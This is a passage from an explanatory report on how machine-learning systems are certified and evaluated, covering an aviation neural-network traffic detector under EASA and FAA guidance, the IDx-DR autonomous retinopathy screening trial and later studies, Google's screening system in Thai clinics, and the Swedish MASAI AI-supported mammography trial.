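| Implementation | Converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer |
| Inference model verification | Checks speed, memory use and accuracy again after the conversion |
| Independent data and learning verification | Confirms that the data met the requirements and that the team used them correctly |
| Requirements verification | Tests the whole system against its original requirements |

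The developer has to measure accuracy before and after the conversion because it can change the model. For example, engineers may replace 32-bit weights with 8-bit ones, which use a quarter of the memory but can take only 256 values. This shifts each weight slightly, so the network may miss an aircraft that it only just detected before. The hardware is also a problem because neural networks often run on graphics processors, which manufacturers did not design to meet avionics rules.

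### A camera that looks for other aircraft

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) applies the process to a traffic detector as a worked example. The report comes from a second joint project, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021. The detector is a Daedalean product, so the company had a commercial interest in showing that such a system could gain approval.

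The detector is meant to supplement TCAS by finding aircraft that carry no transponder. A camera on the nose takes 12-megapixel images, and ordinary software cuts each one into about 54 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A neural network searches each tile, draws a box around anything it identifies as an aircraft, and gives the aircraft's type and a confidence value between 0 and 1.

Conventional software, called a tracker, then links the boxes from successive images into tracks. It reports a track only after further detections confirm it. If the network misses the aircraft in a few images, the tracker extends the track using the aircraft's earlier movement. The designers gave the network only single images because conventional software can handle movement over time and is easier to analyse.

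The operational design domain covers daytime flight in good visibility, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset. The aircraft must be at least 300 feet above the ground, and it may bank up to 60 degrees and pitch up or down up to 30 degrees. The detections go to a pilot's display in one version and to a computer that flies the aircraft by itself in the other.

### What the data must cover

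The statistical argument for the network assumes that the test images and the images it receives in flight come from the same probability distribution. The developer therefore lists the conditions that could affect the result, such as altitude, the position of the sun, the size of the other aircraft in the image, brightness and contrast. The data set must contain these conditions in the same proportions as in flight. Six conditions with five ranges each would give 15,625 combinations, so even ten images of each combination would require more than 150,000 images.

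Data must be checked for combinations of conditions as well as for each condition separately. Cima and colleagues recall a well-known story about a tank detector that learned to recognise only the time of day. Half its photographs could have shown tanks and half could have been taken in the morning, but the data would still be useless if all the tank photographs were taken in the morning.

Daedalean found a similar error in one of its own networks, which identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. The training images included a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-shaped mount. Researchers can look for such mistakes with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a result. Cima and colleagues warn that these maps can give false confidence, because in published tests some kinds of map did not depend on what the network had learned.

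A list of conditions can also omit something that matters. Each tile consists of 786,432 numbers, and nobody can describe in advance which combinations a camera over Switzerland might produce. Developers can train a second network to compress and reconstruct images, then treat a poor reconstruction as statistical evidence, though not proof, that an image is unfamiliar.

### Limiting the error on new images

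A network generalises if it performs about as well on new images as on those used in development. Cima and colleagues express the guarantee in this form:

average error in use < average error in development + ε

Here ε is a margin for unseen data. It shrinks as the data set grows, and its size depends heavily on which data the developer uses to calculate it.

Suppose the developer finishes training and then tests the network once on n new, independent images. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

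ε = √(ln 20 / 2n).

For 10,000 images, ε is about 0.012. If the network gets 3% of them wrong, its true error rate is below about 4.2%. This limit does not depend on the number of weights in the network.

A bound calculated from the training images has to be much wider. Training selects the network that fits those images best, so the bound must hold for every network that training could have selected. If there are M of them, the simplest version is

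ε = √((ln M + ln 20) / 2n).

A network with 10 million weights of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln M is about 222 million. With a million training images, the margin ε is about 10.5, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 1.1 trillion images. More refined theories give smaller margins, but these are usually still too wide to be useful for large networks. Such networks can memorise images with random labels, so a low training error is by itself weak evidence that a network will perform well on new images.

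The test set avoids this problem only if the developer does not use it to choose the network. If a team tests 100 networks on the same 10,000 images and keeps the best, the margin rises from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points. Cima and colleagues say developers must control such comparisons carefully. The images must also be independent, because 10,000 consecutive video frames from a few flights provide much less evidence than 10,000 separate scenes.

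### From errors per image to failures per encounter

The pilot needs the system to find the other aircraft in time. Suppose the camera takes ten images of an approaching aircraft before the pilot must act, the network misses the aircraft in 10% of images on average, and the tracker needs three detections to confirm a track. If the misses are independent, the system fails only when the network misses the aircraft in at least eight of the ten images, which happens in about one encounter in 2.7 million.

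However, misses often occur together. An aircraft that is hard to see against a forest in one image will probably be hard to see in the next. Suppose the aircraft is this hard to see in 1% of encounters, and the network misses it in 90% of the images from those encounters and 9.2% of the images from the rest. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the system now fails in 93% of the difficult encounters, or about one in 108 of all encounters, which is roughly 25,000 times as often as if the misses were independent.

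If an aircraft has one such encounter every 100 flight hours, the system fails about once in 11,000 hours. The target for a major failure in a transport aircraft is at most once in 100,000 hours. Cima and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the average error separately in different parts of the operational design domain, because the overall average can be acceptable even when the error in one part is too high. This helps only if the developer has identified the right parts to measure.

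The tracker also filters out false detections. If the network wrongly detects an aircraft in one tile in 1,000, about one image in 19 contains a false box. The tracker can remove most of these by requiring matching boxes in several images, but a cloud that resembles an aircraft for ten seconds could still produce a track.

Some trackers give more weight to detections with high confidence, which works only if the confidence values are accurate. If they are, about 700 out of 1,000 boxes with a confidence of 0.7 should contain an aircraft. Cima and colleagues report that modern neural networks often fail this test, though developers can correct the values after training.

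### Whether a monitor can make up for a weak network

Some engineers propose accepting a network with little assurance and adding a simple, fully certified monitor that switches to a safe backup when something goes wrong. This can work for an aircraft taxiing on the ground, where the monitor can apply the brakes if it detects that the aircraft has strayed from the centreline.

Cima and colleagues doubt that an outside monitor would work for traffic detection. A monitor that could recognise every missed aircraft would have to find aircraft in images, so it would be as hard to certify as the network. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures without making them less frequent, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop when one occurs. The report concludes that the network, the tracker and the check for unfamiliar images should together receive a high assurance level, which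 an outside monitor cannot lower.

### The rules in late 2026

EASA's concept papers are guidance, not law. When an applicant proposes a learned component, the agency can write special conditions, which are requirements for a novel feature that the existing rules do not cover. EASA says it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through such conditions.

General rules will take longer. Under the plan in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the agency will first set a common framework and ways of complying with it. It will then adapt the rules for each area of aviation, starting with the areas named in the EU AI Act, the general European law on AI. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports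 that the consultation lasted three months.

According to Unmanned Airspace, a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the separate areas of aviation. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not yet list one at the end of May 2026, and the agency's paper for the September conference mentions only the first proposal.

The industry standard is also late. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE began work on it in 2019. The standard, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, would do for learned components roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software. A presentation on the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reports that the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and gives a target date of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of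 31 December.

### The American approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* came out in July 2024, more than four years after EASA's first plan. Both agencies support the joint standard and want to start with less critical uses. EASA wrote general objectives first and is refining them through projects, whereas the FAA agrees criteria with individual applicants in documents called issue papers and intends to write general guidance once it has enough experience.

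The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for models that do not change in service. Those regulations require equipment to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards, whatever the technology, so the FAA thinks the gap is in the methods for showing compliance. EASA, by contrast, is writing new specifications, partly because the AI Act requires a response.

EASA's levels describe the human role, whereas the FAA mainly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The FAA also insists on treating AI as a computer or an algorithm. In its view, calling a program a copilot obscures who is responsible and leads pilots to expect it to fail as a person would. EASA writes about human-AI teaming and trustworthiness, although it too asks who remains responsible for each decision.

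EASA's scheme covers ethics, while the FAA's does not. The difference matters less when unfair performance affects safety. The FAA gives the example of a monitor of pilots' health that works better for some ethnic groups than for others. Its designer would have to correct this on safety grounds.

For evidence, the FAA is exploring a framework called the Overarching Properties, which it developed with NASA and industry. A developer must show three things:

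- intent: the specified behaviour is what the users need
- correctness: the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions
- innocuity: anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm.

The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. For example, one network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, a behaviour that nobody had specified and that no requirement would have led a tester to look for.

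### Objections to the scheme

The most serious gap is for critical functions, because developers could not use the draft of ED-324 above assurance level C. The FAA requires level B for software that could cause an incorrect ACAS X advisory, so the draft standard would not cover a neural network that replaced the logic table, even with a safety net.

SAE International and EUROCAE defend the limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The FAA wrote in 2024 that shared methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years with focused research. Experience at level C will show whether developers can follow the process. Supporting the failure rates expected at level B will take much longer, because showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 30 million hours without a failure.

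Luettig and colleagues applied EASA's guidance to their program for recognising the lights attached to an aircraft's computers. They met the main development objectives but found that the guidance lacked detailed instructions for how to meet its objectives. Many other objectives did not apply, because EASA had written them for systems that work with a person and this one works alone. The proposed Issue 03 may suit such systems better, since it covers operations without a human user present. On the lack of detail, EASA says it will refine the guidance with experience, which leaves early applicants to negotiate much of the evidence themselves.

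The scheme also fits poorly with systems that keep learning. The W-shaped process verifies one finished model, so a model that changed during a flight would no longer be the one the developer had tested. ED-324 excludes such systems, and the FAA treats them as a lower-priority research topic. Developers can instead record data in service, train a new version on the ground and submit it for approval. This keeps the evidence valid but delays every improvement, including corrections of known errors. The FAA says that methods for approving revisions should be proportionate but has not specified how much of the original evidence a developer could reuse.

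### Whether any learned component has been certified

In November 2024 Luettig and colleagues wrote that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. EASA's paper for September 2026 says applications to assist aircrew are being explored. Neither source identifies a learned component certified for flight at any assurance level.

The FAA's roadmap describes ACAS X as using risk models "developed through machine learning", but its logic table is not a learned component.

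Daedalean says it applied in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design, for its traffic detector. By April 2022 both the FAA and EASA had issued papers setting out the questions to resolve. The company planned to have the detector certified at level C in 2023, and to reach level B in 2024 for a system that could land an aircraft in an emergency. Luettig and colleagues made their statement that commercial aircraft contained no AI after the 2023 target date had passed.

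## Screening for diabetic eye disease without a specialist

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a machine-learning system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. No clinician has to check its findings. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, call it the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. The authorisation came almost two years before EASA published its first plan for artificial intelligence. The maker of IDx-DR now sells it as LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. A clinic employee still has to take the photographs, and somebody has to make sure the patient sees a specialist if the result calls for it.

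### The disease and the photographs

High blood sugar damages the small vessels of the retina. The earliest visible signs are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessel walls. Later the vessels may bleed or leak fatty deposits called exudates. In the most advanced stage, proliferative retinopathy, fragile new vessels grow and can bleed into the eye. Fluid can also collect in the macula, the centre of the retina, and this swelling (macular oedema) damages the sharpest part of vision.

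Treatment for diabetic eye disease works best early, often before the patient notices symptoms. Abràmoff and colleagues report that more than 24,000 people in the United States lose some of their vision to the disease each year, and that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. Testing at the clinics where patients already go for diabetes care could reach some of those who are not examined often enough.

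The operator uses one particular camera, the Topcon NW400, and takes two photographs of each eye. One is centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the macula. The clinic's computer sends all four photographs to the maker's server, where an algorithm first checks the focus, colour, exposure and field of view. If it rejects the set, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and can try three more times.

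### From lesions to a referral

The diagnostic software has separate detectors for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates, which are all signs of damage to the retina. Most of the detectors are convolutional neural networks, which scan an image for local patterns. The developers trained these networks on more than a million small patches of retinal photographs. Another learned algorithm then combines the detectors' outputs into a single result for the patient.

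The maker has not published the code, so the following example is invented. Suppose the detectors give scores of 0.6 for microaneurysms, 0.5 for haemorrhages and 0.1 for exudates, and the combining step weights them by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The total is 0.41, so the program would refer the patient if the threshold were 0.40 but not if it were 0.45. IDx fixed the real threshold before the trial began.

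A positive result means the clinic should refer the patient to an eye care professional. A negative result ends with the instruction "rescreen in 12 months", as quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. The result is positive if the system detects "more than mild" retinopathy, or macular oedema, in either eye. This threshold follows American guidelines, under which people with no disease or mild disease need only a yearly check.

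Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this design is more robust than a single network trained on whole images, and less prone to racial bias, because haemorrhages look the same whatever the patient's race. The design also gives engineers intermediate results to inspect. But nobody has defined a haemorrhage in terms of pixels, so each detector still has the specification problem that Goodloe described for photographs of birds. The detectors can also mistake the shiny inner membrane common in younger retinas for exudates, which probably explains why specificity in the trial was higher in people over 65.

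### The pivotal trial

The trial ran at ten US primary care sites from January to July 2017. It enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes, no symptoms of eye disease and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The clinics' own staff operated IDx-DR after four hours of training, and none of them had photographed eyes before.

Certified photographers then took stereo photographs of the same patients, covering more than twice as much of the retina as the first images. They also performed optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that measures the thickness of the retina. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing the program's results, and the majority grade was the reference standard.

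Of the 900 participants, 819 had both a grade from the centre and a result from IDx-DR. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, as estimated with the statistical model chosen in advance. IDx-DR also flagged 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight. It gave a result for 96.1% of the people the centre could grade, although about a quarter of patients needed eye drops first.

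Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. To succeed, however, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% interval for specificity starts at 88.3%, above both the threshold and the target. The interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, well above the 75% threshold, but the true figure could still be below the 85% target.

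Missing results add some uncertainty, because forty participants had no grade from the centre. If the program had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

### Targets in place of requirements

The IDx-DR trial protocol served many of the same purposes as written requirements in conventional certification. It specified the patients, the camera, the operators' training, what counted as disease and who would decide whether a patient had it. A tester could then check each result against the centre's grade, and the system's totals against limits that IDx had discussed with the FDA beforehand.

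Limits like these mean little if a maker can adjust the software or the analysis after seeing the results. An outside company therefore locked the software and held the images and results, which IDx could not access until the trial was over. This separation mattered because IDx paid for the trial and had ties to several of its authors.

IDx-DR had to meet a performance target, which allowed for some errors. It missed 25 people with diabetic eye disease and still passed, and nobody had to explain any individual miss. Avionics software has to meet requirements, so when it fails a test, engineers must correct the fault or justify it.

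The FDA also examined the software by more familiar methods. The agency's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, lists a hazard analysis, software requirements, traceability and tests at several levels. Because IDx-DR came through the De Novo route, the FDA also wrote special controls for later devices of the same kind. Makers must report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals, train the operators, and have a protocol for judging which changes could affect safety. The controls set no minimum accuracy, so targets can differ between devices. Innolitics' overview of a later device's file lists a specificity of 85.18% against a goal of 87%, a shortfall the file describes as harmless because sensitivity was high.

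### What the trial could not show

The trial measured how well the system agreed with expert graders when it examined each patient on one day. It did not follow patients to find out whether they were treated or kept their sight. The FDA accepted the risk of missed cases partly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next screening may catch them. If each screening missed 13% of cases independently, two in a row would miss 1.7%.

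The program's errors on repeat tests of the same person are probably not independent. In a separate test for the FDA, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and the program gave the same answer every time for 23 of them. That is good evidence of consistency, but it also means that if the program misses the disease once, it will often miss it again unless the disease has become more obvious.

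Some groups were too small to support firm conclusions, with only 12 Asian people among the 819 participants. The paper also reports that people without a complete pair of results did not differ significantly by race from the rest, which is hard to reconcile with its table. Black participants made up 47% of the incomplete group and 28% of the complete one, a gap that chance would produce about once in a thousand trials. The incomplete group includes people whom the reading centre could not grade, so the gap may have nothing to do with the software.

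IDx-DR also looks for only one disease. It gave a negative result to six of 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. A patient with a negative result could easily assume that their eyes are healthy, and the label warns against this.

In an earlier laboratory study, an almost identical version reached 97% sensitivity on a standard set of photographs, about ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. The reference grades in that study came from the same photographs the program analysed, so the graders could not find disease that was not visible in them.

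### How often an alarm is right

A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely it is that she has the disease. This probability is called the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. The table takes 1,000 patients and a program with 87% sensitivity and 91% specificity:

| Share with the disease | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
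|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 174 | 26 | 72 | 71% |
| 5% | About 44 | About 6 | About 86 | 34% |
| 1% | About 9 | About 1 | About 89 | 9% |

In the first row, 200 people have the disease and the program finds 87% of them. The other 800 are healthy, and it wrongly flags 9% of them. When the disease is rarer, the program has fewer patients to find and more healthy people to flag by mistake, so most alarms become false even though the program has not changed.

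The first row is close to the trial, where 73% of the alarms were correct, but IDx had recruited extra people with high blood sugar partway through to get enough cases. Without those recruits, 97 of 500 participants (19%) had more than mild disease. A clinic whose patients have had diabetes for only a few years, or already have regular eye examinations, might be closer to the second row.

When disease is rare, high specificity greatly increases the share of alarms that are correct. A September 2026 study in Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, found a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 99.7%, and 71.4% of alarms were correct. These figures imply that only about 1% of participants had disease that needed referral. At that prevalence, only about one in eleven alarms would have been correct for a program with IDx-DR's specificity.

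The FDA did not consider false alarms a significant risk to patients, since people with diabetes should see an eye specialist every year anyway. That reasoning is weaker where there are few specialists.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retinal specialists, for 4.5 million patients with diabetes, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Half of these doctors practise in Bangkok. Nurses elsewhere photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and could wait ten weeks for a reply. Google's deep-learning system could in principle give an answer within ten minutes.

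For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues visited 11 clinics over eight months, watched screenings and interviewed the nurses who used the system. MIT Technology Review's account, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, reports that nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often taking the photographs in bad light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

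When the system rejected a photograph, the patient had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses saw no sign of disease in the rejected photographs and thought the trip pointless. Some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted. The system also needed an internet connection to process each image. One nurse said patients had waited since six in the morning, while the clinic screened only ten people in two hours.

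In response, the team had eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patients' records before anybody had to travel, according to Beede (2020) in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. When the system worked, nurses could tell a patient about a positive result immediately, and referrals went out sooner.

None of this would show up in a measurement of accuracy on readable images, where the system did well. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, with funding from Google and a Bangkok hospital. For disease that threatened sight, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. Retinal specialists who read the same images as a safety check had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity. The system's sensitivity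 is not comparable with IDx-DR's 87%, because severe disease is easier to see than the moderate disease that IDx-DR also has to find.

In the study, 31.5% of patients were referred, including those with unreadable images or poor eyesight. Thailand aims to screen 2.7 million people a year, or 60% of its patients with diabetes. At the same rate, that would produce about 850,000 referrals a year, or nearly 570 for every ophthalmologist in the country. Software can remove the wait for a reading, but referred patients still need someone to examine them.

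### When a photograph cannot be read

Giving no result for a poor photograph is a safety measure, and a missing result can be a sign of disease. In the IDx-DR trial, 10 of the 33 people without a result from the software had more than mild retinopathy. Under the software's label, clinics should therefore retest such patients at once or refer them. Counting every missing result as a referral would give the trial a sensitivity of 88% and lower its specificity from 89.5% to 86%. Sensitivity would drop to 83% if clinics sent those people home.

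Rejection rates vary widely with who takes the photographs. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, described a 2024 study at Temple University in Philadelphia in which 42.5% of photographs from nine primary care sites were unusable, compared with 14.5% from two eye clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs at the primary care sites, while the eye clinics had a photographer trained in eye imaging. All the operators had been trained on the camera, but some of the pictures showed an eyelid or the curtains. The IDx-DR trial also used novices, and almost all their patients got a result, so it seems that skill or care can fade once a trial's supervision ends.

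Software can also accept photographs that are too poor to read. In September 2025, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reported on 343 people at a community health centre in Moga, India. Human graders could not read the photographs of 50 eyes, 21 of which had cataracts. The software rejected only four of the 686 eyes, so it reported results from images in which experts could not see enough to judge. A clinic manager would still see this as an improvement on the Thai system, because hardly anyone has to come back.

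### Accuracy in routine use

The pooled results of later studies look reassuring. An October 2026 review, *From validation to public health impact*, cites an analysis of 34 real-world studies in which average sensitivity was 94% and average specificity 89%, counting only readable images. The analysis attributes part of the variation between studies to camera type and the country's income level.

Leaving out unreadable images makes a program look more accurate than it is. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, published in January 2026, compared the program with an ophthalmologist's examination. For severe retinopathy, the program had a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 90.5%, but all the study's accuracy figures fell when the researchers included patients with no photograph or an unusable one.

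The choice of reference standard can matter even more. A 2025 review, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, describes a Dutch study in which specialists graded the same patients' images on two scales. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% on one and 68% on the other, because the scales set different thresholds for referral. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was only about 62% to 64%, compared with 37 out of 38 in the American trial. The advertised sensitivities of two products may therefore differ because they were measured against different definitions of the disease.

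Macular oedema is particularly hard to detect in flat photographs because they do not show thickness directly. In the IDx-DR trial, even expert readers using stereo photographs identified only 6 of the 19 cases found by OCT. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19, perhaps because those patients also had other damage. The software used in Moga detected macular oedema in about a quarter of the eyes where human graders saw it.

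*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) counts more than 20 AI-based eye programs on sale in the European Union. According to Innolitics, the FDA file for EyeArt, a rival of IDx-DR, gives sensitivities of 92.9% to 100% and specificities of 85.2% to 92.0% across patient groups in a trial of 655 people. Makers of a third system, AEYE-DS, report three trials with more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026). Because the products were tested in separate trials with different patients, these results cannot be used to rank them.

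Changing a screening system's camera can effectively make it a new product. IDx-DR's maker developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one image per eye with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the company's separate trial of this version at eight clinics in 2023.

*The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, a Danish study from June 2026, found many false alarms and noted that no threshold for sensitivity or specificity is universally accepted. England has considered a more cautious arrangement, in which software replaces only the first human grader. In the evaluation described in Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, every positive case still goes to a person, and staff recheck a random 10% of the negatives.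 The recheck lets them estimate how many cases the software misses, which a clinic that relies entirely on the program's answer cannot do. For example, if staff checked 1,000 of 10,000 negatives and found five people with disease, they could estimate that the software had missed about 50.

### After the referral

Finding the disease helps only if the patient reaches a specialist. In the Temple study, the follow-up appointment rate was 58% for primary care and 80% for the eye clinics. Suppose 100 people in a primary care clinic have the disease, the program flags 87, and 58% of those get an appointment. About 50 reach a specialist. Raising the program's sensitivity to 95% would bring that number to about 55, while raising the follow-up rate to 80% would bring it to about 70. A clinic like this may therefore get more patients to a specialist by having someone telephone them than by using a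 better algorithm.

Screening patients on the spot can help more of them complete it, although this does not ensure that they get treatment. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial called ACCESS, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%.

### Who is liable for a missed case

IDx-DR reads retinal photographs without a clinician judging the image, so responsibility for a mistake is less clear than when an ophthalmologist misreads one. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports that the manufacturer accepts liability for the reading by contract, and calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. Without such a contract, a family doctor would carry the risk for a finding that she is not trained to check.

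The promise is a private agreement, not a condition of approval. FDA's *510(k) Summary K213037* (2022), which covers a 2022 version of the device, states that the agency does not evaluate contract liability warranties. A clinic would have to read its contract to learn what the maker covers, and other makers need not offer the same terms.

The contract also makes the clinic responsible for much of the screening process. If the program correctly reports disease and nobody refers the patient, the clinic is at fault. It is probably also at fault if staff test someone already diagnosed with retinopathy, or send a patient home after the software has failed to give a result. Responsibility is harder to assign when an operator submits a poor photograph that the software should have rejected.

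Even when the program clearly misses the disease, the patient may find it hard to bring a claim. The maker discloses on the label that the program finds about 87% of cases, so it could argue that a missed patient is one of the expected 13% and that the product worked as described. The patient would also have to show that the disease was visible on the day of the test, which may have been a year or more before she noticed any loss of sight.

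## Reading mammograms with AI, and how advice changes the reader

IDx-DR reports a finding that no clinician has to check. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a program instead advised radiologists, who decided whether a woman needed further tests. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) write in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that, to their knowledge, MASAI is the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening.

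European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, because a single reader misses some cancers. Double reading found cancer in only about five women in 1,000, so radiologists spend most of their time confirming that images are normal. Many countries also have too few breast radiologists. The Swedish researchers wanted to know whether software could pick out the examinations that need a second reader.

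### One reader or two

The program, Transpara 1.7, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The score determined how many radiologists read the images and what they saw:

| Score | Radiologists | Information from the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Score |
| 8–9 | One | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 9.8 or above, labelled "10H" | Two | The same, plus a flag for extra-high risk |

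The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were told to switch on the marks only after reading the images. This gave them a chance to find an abnormality before seeing the program's marks. Hernström and colleagues wanted the early score to create a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists raise fewer false alarms when they know cancer is unlikely and overlook less when they know it is likely. If an examination had the extra-high-risk flag, radiologists were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was obviously false.

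Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
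| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false positives. It also took 44% fewer readings, mostly because only examinations with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total, got a second reader. The number of readings would have fallen by about as much even if the program's scores had been useless, so the reduction is worthwhile only if the single readings are safe.

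The benefit seems to have grown during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives detection rates among the first 80,033 women of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. These rates and the final totals imply that screening found roughly 94 cancers with AI and 58 without it among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the program and came to trust it more, but chance could also explain a change of this size.

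### Cancers that appear between screening rounds

The detection rate leaves out the cancers that radiologists miss, because women with a normal result do not have a biopsy. A higher rate therefore does not prove that the new method is safe. A single reader with AI could find many small, slow-growing cancers and still miss some dangerous ones that a second reader would have caught.

A missed cancer is often found when it causes symptoms before the next screening. Doctors call it an interval cancer if it is diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The number of interval cancers was the main outcome of MASAI, and the researchers had to wait at least two years after the last examination to count them.

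Some interval cancers are not reading errors. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 69% of cases, the radiologists saw no sign of cancer. Randomisation should divide such cases about equally between trial groups, so a large enough difference in interval cancers can still reveal worse reading, but these cases make small differences harder to detect.

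*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading (about 82 women in all) and 1.76 with double reading (about 93).

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. This makes sense when the new method has another advantage, in this case less work for radiologists. The margin was 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of its interval cancer rate to the control group's stayed below 1.20. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 19 more interval cancers among 53,000 women. Statistics cannot determine the margin, so someone has to judge whether that risk is acceptable.

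The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading passed. That range runs from about 33 fewer interval cancers to 17 more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which was correct about the count, but the trial did not establish that the method reduces interval cancers.

AI-supported reading also only narrowly met the margin. If each group had had 88 interval cancers, the ratio would have been 1.00, but the upper limit would have been about 1.34 and AI-supported reading would have failed the test.

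Gommers and colleagues report a clearer difference in sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In the AI group, screening detected 338 of about 420 known cancers, a total that includes interval cancers. Finding more cancers raises sensitivity even if the extra ones are harmless. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, 93, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra detections, and the value of that part depends on whether those cancers would have done harm.

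### Whether the extra cancers needed finding

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. An overdiagnosed woman goes through treatment without benefiting from it. Doctors cannot tell which patients were overdiagnosed, so the researchers compared the types of cancer in the two groups.

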